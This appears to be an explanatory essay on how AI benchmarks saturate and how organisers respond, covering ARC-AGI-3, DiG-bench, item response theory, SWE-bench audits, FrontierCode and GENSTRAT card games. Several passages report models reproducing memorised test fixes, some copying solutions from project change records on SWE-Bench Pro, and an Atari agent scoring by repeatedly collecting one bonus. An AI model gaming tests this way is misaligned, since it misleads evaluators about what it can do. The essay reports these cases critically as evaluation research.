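Identical conditions are still valuable for comparing companies' models. Each provider's adapter is different, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves, so a lead of a few points may come from the adapter. With adapters, the leading models also score too close to 100% to rank.

However, identical conditions may not suit every model equally. In the standard harness, a model depends on the notes it chooses to write, so Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could mean that it learns new games better, or just that it takes better notes. The standard conditions also aren't fully uniform, because a provider may let its model use tools on its own servers, where ARC Prize can't see them. Someone choosing a model to use in Codex should probably ignore the standard score. So should someone assessing whether a model is dangerous, because weak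 test conditions can hide what it can do.

The choice of harness also affects the comparison with people. Without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, below the 100% quoted for humans but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and it was playing harder games. It was therefore probably better at these games than most of the people who tried them.

### Whether the skill transfers

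In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence. He thought the most important unknown was how robust Astra's ability to build models of its surroundings would be. Testing it on other games with hidden rules is one way to find out.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 new games, 49 of them private. As in ARC-AGI-3, players must discover the rules and the goal, but each position is a short string of text instead of a grid. In one game, the player uses an object marked "n" to build a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. The player can discover by experimenting that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. Many games have a separate area for such experiments, and players can explore without penalty as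 long as they stay within the step limit.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model that played them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18. When the researchers gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. Evidently it could plan and carry out the moves, but it mostly couldn't discover the rules.

Prime Agent, which combines Opus 5 with a more elaborate harness, had recently scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. On the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench, it did no better than Opus 5 in the researchers' basic harness. Its high ARC-AGI-3 score therefore did not reflect a general skill at discovery added by the harness.

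This doesn't mean that elaborate harnesses are useless or that nothing transfers. DiG-bench's basic harness already preserves a model's reasoning where the provider allows it, and the games are short enough that Opus 5 never lost any of its history, so Prime Agent may have had little left to improve. Battleday and colleagues also sorted the games by difficulty for models, so the hardest 20 are by design those on which models did badly. They mostly ran each model once per game, too few times to detect a modest improvement.

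It is also unclear whether a typical person would win more games than Opus 5, because the researchers report no average score for people. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, but the researchers recruited partly from puzzle enthusiasts and academics, and some attempts took over an hour.

Battleday and colleagues also made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal. The same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in March. Battleday and colleagues think part of the original difficulty lies in seeing and reasoning about space. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

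The text versions can't establish that, because they changed several things at once. Gemini kept its earlier reasoning, the positions were short enough to remember, and the games came from the easier public set. The researchers also could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly. OpenAI's experiment is a cleaner test of one cause, because it improved Sol's memory without changing the grids, and the score nearly tripled.

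Training on similar games could also explain some of the recent progress. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many kinds of interactive tasks that many short games resemble tasks from that training. If so, a high score on new games with hidden rules is good evidence of how well a model will do on other short games, but weaker evidence of how well it will do on tasks that take days or have no clear way to win.

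The DiG-bench tests ended on 11 August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they don't show how the models that reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would do on DiG-bench. But Astra failed some of Aggarwal and Welleck's small games even when the games paused to give it time to reason.

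## How saturation is measured and what organisers do about it

Models from two companies now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when run with their providers' adapters. Most people would call the benchmark saturated, which could mean that the top scores are close to the maximum, that the leaders score so similarly that luck could explain their order, or that a higher score no longer predicts better results on anything outside the test.

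The signs of saturation don't always occur together. In the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), the winners lost about half their games, yet most neighbouring versions of the standard planners performed too similarly to rank. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, developers raised their scores towards 100%, but one developer found that these scores did not reliably predict results on the hidden games.

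Errors in a benchmark can make its highest achievable score uncertain. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. A model that knew every answer might therefore score only about 94%.

### When a lead is too small to count

Suppose agent A clears 460 of 500 held-out levels and agent B clears 450. The standard error of a success rate s over n levels is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s.

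| Agent | Success rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1.2 points | 89.6% to 94.4% |
| B | 90% | 1.3 points | 87.4% to 92.6% |

The intervals overlap. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points, so A would need a lead of about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. To confirm a lead of 2 points, each agent would have to play nearly 1,600 levels.

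A lead can pass the test even when the intervals overlap. If B had cleared 440 levels, the intervals would still overlap slightly, but A's 4-point lead would pass. It also matters whether both agents played the same levels. Suppose they did, and B failed every level A failed plus ten more. If the agents were equally good, the chance that all ten of those levels would favour the same agent is 1 in 512. The level-by-level results would then be strong evidence that A is better, which nobody could tell from the original totals of 92% and 90% alone.

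### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how closely the leading models were bunched on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They drew most of these from developers' reports and widely cited papers, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. For each benchmark, they took the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of tasks n, and calculated

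R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. It depends on R, the gap between first and fifth place divided by an estimate of the noise. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The estimated noise is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

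Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

These counts depend heavily on the use of √n in place of n, which treats Math-500's 500 problems as if there were only 22. The aim was to stop a few huge benchmarks from looking almost free of noise. With the usual formula, the noise on Math-500 would be 0.7 points and S would be 0.14, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to the whole sample, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

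The index also doesn't measure how close the leaders are to the maximum, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the leading models scored only about 79%, which fits the study's definition of stagnation rather than saturation.

### Which design choices made a difference

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high or very high for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with the number of tasks comes partly from the index's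 formula, in which more tasks mean less noise. The advice to use more tasks is still sound, because they can reveal smaller differences.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Several choices that designers often recommend showed no reliable benefit:

- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice.
- Varied questions did no better than questions built from templates.
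- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

The study concludes that keeping test questions private did not slow saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturate as often as public ones, about half the time, there is still about a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four would be saturated. Even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, so the study can't show that it doesn't.

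The researchers' advice not to rely on secrecy alone is still reasonable, because developers can train on tasks similar to the hidden ones, and models may simply get better at the task.

### Item response theory

An average score treats every task as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates what each task contributes. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system passes a task is

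P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's discrimination, which determines how quickly the chance of passing changes with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a = 2, a system one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system one unit below passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the task barely separates the two systems.

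Researchers start with a table of which systems passed which tasks. They guess each system's ability, find the task difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

The theory also explains why very easy tasks separate strong systems poorly. The information a task gives about a system's ability is a² · P(1 − P), which is greatest when the system passes half the time and about 25 times smaller when it passes 99% of the time. A benchmark of tasks that the leaders pass 99% of the time would need about 25 times as many tasks to measure them as precisely as one of tasks they pass half the time.

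### Which Atari games separated the agents

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied this method to published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games. It counted a score at or above the human reference as a pass. Every method passed Krull, and none passed Alien, Asteroids, Bowling, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or Private Eye. Pass-or-fail results on these eight games could not separate the methods, mostly because the games were too hard, although the underlying scores may have differed.

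They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the other 41. The journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020), gives values for some of them:

| Game | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | −2.65 | 1.45 |
| Asterix | 0.35 | 58.27 |
| Seaquest | 2.11 | 19.30 |
| Hero | 7.44 | 0.52 |
| Tennis | 8.22 | −0.13 |

Asterix divides the methods almost perfectly into those that pass and those that fail. Such an extreme result is probably partly luck, because there are only about 40 methods and many are closely related. Hero is very difficult but does little to separate methods of similar ability.

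Tennis had negative discrimination, meaning that more capable methods were less likely to pass. This is probably because an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so a method that has learned very little can get a respectable score. Three other Atari games and six of the 154 GVGAI levels in the analysis also had negative discrimination.

Organisers could remove games with negative discrimination to get a cleaner ranking, but Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that a game may have negative discrimination because it requires something the generally strong methods lack. Removing it would hide a real weakness and make the agents look more general than they are.

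### A measure of generality

The same researchers proposed a way to measure whether an agent's failures follow difficulty. Their example is a pocket calculator, which people consider general at multiplication even though it can't handle very long numbers. They would not say the same of a calculator that multiplied only even numbers. The measure is

γ = 1 / Σ σₕ²

where σₕ² is the variance of the agent's scores on tasks of difficulty h, and the sum runs over all levels of difficulty. Suppose that a benchmark has four levels of difficulty with four games each. One agent passes all the games at the two easier levels and none of the others, so every variance is 0 and γ is infinite. Another passes two games at each level, so each variance is 0.25 and γ is 1. Both pass half the games, but only the first agent's failures are explained by difficulty.

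An agent that fails every game also has an infinite γ, so γ is useful only alongside a measure of ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found almost no correlation between γ and ability (−0.16 on Atari and −0.03 on GVGAI). They concluded that progress on these benchmarks had not come mainly from sacrificing generality.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't support a claim of generality. The measure covers only the tested games, and the Atari methods trained separately on each one. The measure also depends on which other agents are in the sample, because their results are used to estimate each game's difficulty. Adding new agents could therefore change an old agent's measured generality even if the old agent played the same.

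### Tests that adapt, and scores that predict

Organisers can delay saturation by using item response theory to choose the tasks that are most informative about each system. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate each existing question's difficulty and discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones). They then tested other models at many points during training, always choosing the question that would reveal most about the model's current ability.

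One study measured saturation by how consistently scores rose as training continued. With ten questions per benchmark, its method of choosing questions gave a rank correlation of 0.76 between training progress and score, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. However, the method only makes better use of existing questions, so it can't help much once a model answers the hardest ones correctly.

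Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a model's result on one benchmark could predict its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. With ten questions, their method cut the average error from 20 places to 10.

Game researchers can rarely check how well a high rank in one competition predicts success elsewhere. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) reviewed the competitions at the 2019 IEEE Conference on Games and found that each used its own software and rules. Researchers usually test a particular version of an algorithm in only one of them. Even within a competition, a result under one time limit may not show how an agent would do under another.

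### What organisers can do

Organisers have five main ways to deal with a saturated benchmark:

| Remedy | Game example | Main cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Mario levels with dead ends | Low, if an algorithm makes the levels | The rules and software, so old agents can play the new levels |
| Secret tasks | ARC-AGI-3's hidden games | High, because people must design games and replace any that leak | Evidence of skill on tasks the developers have not seen |
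| A stricter score | Atari scores relative to world records | Low, if recalculating old scores is enough | The tasks and often the old results |
| Continually generated tasks | AI GameStore | Continuing work to make and check tasks | The novelty of the tasks |
| Closure | General Game Playing, whose annual contests stopped after 2016 | The end of a series of comparable results | The meaning of the earlier scores |

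Organisers can easily separate the leaders again by setting harder tasks or scoring more strictly, but developers still know what kind of test to prepare for. Organisers who want evidence of skill on unfamiliar games need to test entries on secret or newly made games.

The dead ends in the Mario contest also helped a new approach succeed. The 2010 winner, REALM, used rules produced by an evolutionary algorithm for its main decisions and A* search for the detailed moves. The disadvantage of changing the levels is that 2010 scores can't be compared directly with those from 2009.

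Supplying secret games takes a lot of work because organisers use them up. GVGAI needed a new set for every contest. Perez-Liebana and colleagues mention one easier source, which was puzzle games that students at the IT University of Copenhagen designed as coursework. Organisers later added some of these games to the training and validation sets.

A stricter score may only require recalculating existing results, as with the world records. Atari 100k also kept the old games, but it limited how much agents could practise, so researchers had to retrain every agent.

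When tasks are continually generated, scores from different months are comparable only if the tasks are equally hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) presents a method that keeps a bank of questions of known difficulty. If none of them suits a new model, an algorithm searches for questions that the model answers correctly about half the time and places them on the same difficulty scale. Game organisers could similarly reuse a few old games each year, but entrants could then prepare for them. New tasks also don't guarantee a useful ranking, as LiveBench's index of 0.99 shows.

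Benchmark developers dislike retiring their benchmarks and may want to protect their reputation and earlier work. San Joaquin and colleagues add that AI companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models look good. They recommend that whoever retires a benchmark publish the reasons, suggest a replacement and explain how to interpret past results. If only some tasks are faulty, correcting or removing those may be enough.

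Developers often just stop reporting a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The likely reason is saturation, but a company might also leave out a result because the test is expensive or the score is unflattering. An explicit announcement, such as OpenAI's when it abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, removes that doubt.

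Organisers can also keep a benchmark open after it stops separating the leaders. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that such a benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. For example, a model that scored 60% on Math-500 today would clearly be far behind the best.

### Contests that nobody solved

A contest can also end because too few people enter. GVGAI's learning track received four entries in 2017 and two in 2018. In 2017 the organisers invited programs that could invent rules for a given level. They supplied three sample programs and gave entrants a month, but nobody entered. A contest for programs that design levels drew four entrants in 2016, but the next year's contest drew only one, and the organisers cancelled it.

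Entrants had not solved these problems. In 2016, judges preferred the winning program's levels in 78% of comparisons, but most of those levels were either impossible to win or easy. The planning contests attracted many more entrants but also ended before anyone solved their problems.

The Mario organisers largely blamed themselves for the decline of their contest. Togelius and colleagues write that people were unsure which version of the software and which settings each event used, and that results were hard to find. Robin Baumgarten's video of his winning 2009 agent drew about a million views but discouraged some competitors, who thought they could not beat the agent. People were still interested in Mario itself. The track for programs that design levels grew from six entries in 2010 to 11 in 2012, while the playing track declined.

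In a discussion at the 2022 IEEE conference, summarised by QMUL, organisers gave similar reasons for low participation. Many contests are announced only two or three months before the deadline, require entrants to learn complicated software, or compete with events that offer large prizes. The organisers also advised patience. A contest to build attractive settlements in Minecraft took three years to become popular, and the IEEE Conference on Games still listed it in 2026.

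When few people enter a competition, a flat top score is hard to interpret, because it may mean only that nobody has tried to beat it. In 2013, three years after its win, REALM was still the best Mario-playing agent the competition's organisers knew of, but neither of the contests held since that win had attracted enough entrants for an official result.

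## What game results imply for capability evaluations

Coding benchmarks have many entrants. Ganhotra observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that AI companies promote new models with their coding scores, and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. These benchmarks are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when it is well supported. Much of what happened to them in 2026 had already happened to games.

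### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each one starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own. Hidden tests check that the model's fix works and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

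By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

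- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One issue described a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original developers had fixed at the same time.
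- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because they were hard for o3. Those flagged problems number about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and the best model had already scored 81%.

Some models' outputs showed prior knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included a recollection that the software had gained this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 rounds to draw out what they had memorized. Given a short excerpt from one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's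 comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from only the problem's ID.

A model that remembers a fix is much like the Brute, which replayed memorised moves on Atari. But these examples show only that the models remembered some of the problems. OpenAI found signs that exposure made a model more likely to pass, but did not estimate how many points it added. Its conclusion that gains increasingly reflected exposure is convincing for the last few points below the ceiling, but doesn't invalidate the earlier gains, which OpenAI still regards as real progress.

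OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review had found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers had found them in 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That score is suspiciously high. If all the broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%. Some of them instead had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but counting those as passable raises the ceiling only to about 75% to 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests checked for things the instructions left out, presumably by guessing well or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is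 broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Atari agent that kept collecting the same bonus in Bank Heist had similarly found a way to score without making progress.

Games gave researchers experience with memorised answers and shortcuts, but much less with faulty marking. A game's rules settle who won or whether Mario reached the goal, but a programming task usually has many correct solutions, and its tests may accept only some of them. Ganhotra therefore wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would probably have been the most useful of these for SWE-bench Verified, because it would have shown how much of the models'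 progress came from fair problems.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high benchmark scores often produced changes that maintainers would not have accepted. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether maintainers would merge (accept) a model's work.

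Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the original 150 tasks in 2026, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria, some of which are blockers. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Automated tests check whether the code works. A language model judges qualities such as readability, and can adapt the tests so that a correct solution doesn't fail over the name of a function. The model's own tests have to fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect it.

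One task required a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test of behaviour alone would have passed the code. But a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, kept this method but made the tasks larger and the standards stricter. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its model solutions change 67% more files. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the instructions mention only one place.

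| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points on the easier tasks to 28 on the harder ones. The dead ends in the Mario contest likewise showed differences that easier levels did not show.

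FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the new tasks, the benchmark's solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found flaws in the accepted change. Lu and colleagues also gave no score for human programmers, so readers can't tell from Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% how far it is from a competent contributor.

Cognition keeps its tasks private to avoid contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) also aims to avoid it, using tasks from private code that the company licensed from businesses. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so replacing two or three could change the result a lot, however many times each model attempts them.

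### One model, many tests

The comparison with games is weakest on breadth. Agent57 passed the human reference on 57 Atari games, but it trained separately on each, and none of the resulting agents could write code. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's adapter and came second on FrontierCode 2.0. The software around the model differed between tests, but nobody had to train a new model for each one. Results from StarCraft and car racing are good evidence for the claim that benchmark winners are always narrow specialists, but that evidence doesn't transfer easily to a model that does well on such different tasks.

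If a general ability lies behind these results, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Between the two versions of FrontierCode, SWE-2 drops three places and five other models each move by one, so Σd² is 14 and ρ is 0.83.

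The tests can be less closely related than that. When Cognition announced SWE-2, it published scores for seven models on four coding benchmarks. The six rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks are all positive, ranging from 0.54 to 0.82. With only seven models, chance could easily produce the lower values but is less likely to make all six positive. Hofmann and colleagues had found in 2025, with many more models, that a model's result on one benchmark helps predict its rank on another meant to measure the same ability.

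However, scores in different fields could rise together without any general ability. If every developer trained its models separately for coding, mathematics, games and legal work, the one with the most money, data and computing power would probably lead in all four. The scores would then be strongly correlated even if training in one field did not improve performance in the others. Developers do have similar targets, since they sell to similar customers and report many of the same benchmarks.

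Training experiments can help show whether training on some tasks improves performance on others, which correlations alone can't settle. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on 518 web games, and it improved on games it had not seen. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, further reinforcement learning, and SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of the four coding benchmarks. Both results are evidence of transfer between related tasks, but they don't show that practice at coding makes a model better at law. In an earlier experiment, training on about 600 tasks made Gato slower to learn Boxing.

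For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a skill came from general ability or from specific training. A company that wants help with ordinary programming can rely on the skill either way. The difference matters for work that no developer has prepared a model for, because only general ability would help there.

### Predicting results on games that nobody has played

A better way to test a claim of generality is to make predictions about new tasks and then check those predictions. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this with an algorithm that generates two-player card games by combining betting rounds, auctions, card swaps and other parts into new sets of rules. In one game, each player holds three of eight cards and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. A pair of jacks adds three points to a hand, and each king subtracts three.

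The researchers chose 50 varied games and had 12 language models play over 40,000 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three, including GPT-6 Astra, joined in September. A model received the full rules, everything it was entitled to see and a list of legal moves. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The researchers then fitted

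y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε

where y is the number of chips model i gained minus the number model j gained, αᵢ and αⱼ are the strengths of the two models, and ε is chance. GPT-6 Astra came first with a strength of 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, came last with −2.56.

From these results, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how strong the models would be on ten new games, before anyone had played them. The rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.96, about what you would get by swapping three pairs of neighbours in a ranking of ten models. On ten generated games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. The researchers also built six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlations for individual games ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and the correlation was 0.95 when the researchers averaged the models' results over all six.

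The predictions came before the results, so nobody could adjust them to fit, and no model could have memorised solutions to games that did not yet exist. The results from the new betting games are therefore strong evidence that relative skill carries over to new games of a known kind. The results from the other games extend this somewhat further, though those were also short, text-based, two-player games with the rules supplied.

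The game ranking adds information to LMArena, a general ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. After the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, the correlation between models' strength on the 50 games and on the six others was still 0.90. If the two rankings measured the same single ability, the card games should have added little. The plausible range for this correlation is very wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because only ten models played.

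The large differences between the models also helped. Most people could have ranked Llama 3.3 70B below GPT-6 Astra without playing any games. The plausible ranges for the top four models overlap, so someone choosing between them would learn little. Changing the scoring rule altered the ranking more than moving to fresh games did. When the researchers counted wins instead of chips in the same matches, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.77.

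A rank correlation doesn't measure how well any of the models play. If every model made twice as many mistakes on the new games, the order could stay the same and ρ would still be 1. On FrontierCode, the order changed little between versions while every score fell by at least 9 points. GENSTRAT's model strengths also add up to zero by design, so half the models could have strengths above zero even if all of them played terribly.

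To measure absolute skill, the researchers computed perfect play, meaning a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, for 27 of the 50 games. Against it, five leading models nearly broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. But the hardest games, where the models differ most, were too large to solve.

Breaking even against perfect play also doesn't guarantee good results against weak players. In one small game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the theoretically correct strategy, which includes some bluffing. Llama 3.3 70B called every bluff, and Astra lost six chips each time. Each deal was a separate match, with no memory of earlier ones, so Astra could not learn to stop bluffing.

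### Reading a model announcement

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published on 10 September, calls SWE-2 the company's closest model yet to the frontier. It reports these scores, among others:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 44.2% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
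| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

When this is compared with the four claims that a Mario winner might make, each programming task corresponds to a level and each kind of programming work to a game.

The scores support a claim of skill on the tested tasks, but small differences between them are weak evidence that one model is better. The FrontierCode scores come from 100 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 50% could be as much as 5 points, and SWE-2 was only 0.9 points behind Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that changing the configuration of the computers that run a test can by itself shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that different models also ran in different harnesses.

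Showing that a model is skilled at new tasks of the same kind requires held-out tasks. FrontierCode's tasks are private, but Cognition owns both the benchmark and the model, SWE-2. Even if Cognition kept the tasks out of training, its developers could see how each version of SWE-2 scored on them, much as GVGAI entrants could see how their agents scored on the training games.

FrontierCode 2.0 came out less than seven weeks later and provides a better test. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so what it gained from Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks. But it fell further behind the frontier, trailing GPT-6 Astra by 18.9 points instead of 3.3. This doesn't prove that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also lost about 25 points. More likely, the old tasks were too easy to show how far behind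 all three models were.

Terminal-Bench tests another kind of programming work, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands. SWE-2 had the highest score of the seven models in the announcement on version 2.1, but it scored less than half as much as Astra or Fable 5.1 on version 4. Scores on version 2.1 were too close to the maximum to show this difference. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 on both versions, which is modest evidence that Cognition's training helps across several kinds of programming. The announcement includes the weak version 4 result, and it limits its claim that SWE-2 is within a few points of Astra to FrontierCode and DeepSWE.

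All four benchmarks test programming, so they provide no evidence of skill on unfamiliar kinds of task, and Cognition doesn't claim that they do. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date" and also quoted a legal software company that praised the model's work on legal tasks. This praise concerns work outside programming, but a customer's praise is much weaker evidence than a score on tasks the model's developers had not seen.

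Many buyers will care most about Cognition's claim that SWE-2 costs 64% less to run than Fable 5.1 for nearly the same FrontierCode 1.1 score. A company whose work resembles the tasks in that benchmark could reasonably choose SWE-2, but the FrontierCode 2.0 results are more relevant to a company with larger and vaguer tasks.

### Low scores are not permanent limits

People who distrust high scores sometimes trust low ones too much. The clearest example of how quickly a low score can change is ARC-AGI-3, where the best official score rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. In June 2026, the best model scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. By late October, the best score on version 1.1 was 54.6%, though the versions are not identical.

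New benchmarks usually start with low scores because designers choose tasks that current models fail, since a test these models pass is of little use for ranking them. The best score on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%, while the same model scored 51.8% on the full set of 150. Someone who quotes only the lower score is partly reporting how the designers sorted the tasks.

A model can also fail because the test is flawed. Of the 138 problems that o3 failed most often, a majority had serious faults, so most of those failures were unreliable evidence of what models can't do. A harness that supports a model poorly can also lower its score, as the standard harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

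Even when the leading models all share a real limitation, a new method may remove it. Akhtar and colleagues note that benchmarks on which the leading models had all scored similarly low have become useful again after developers introduced models that reason at length or use tools.

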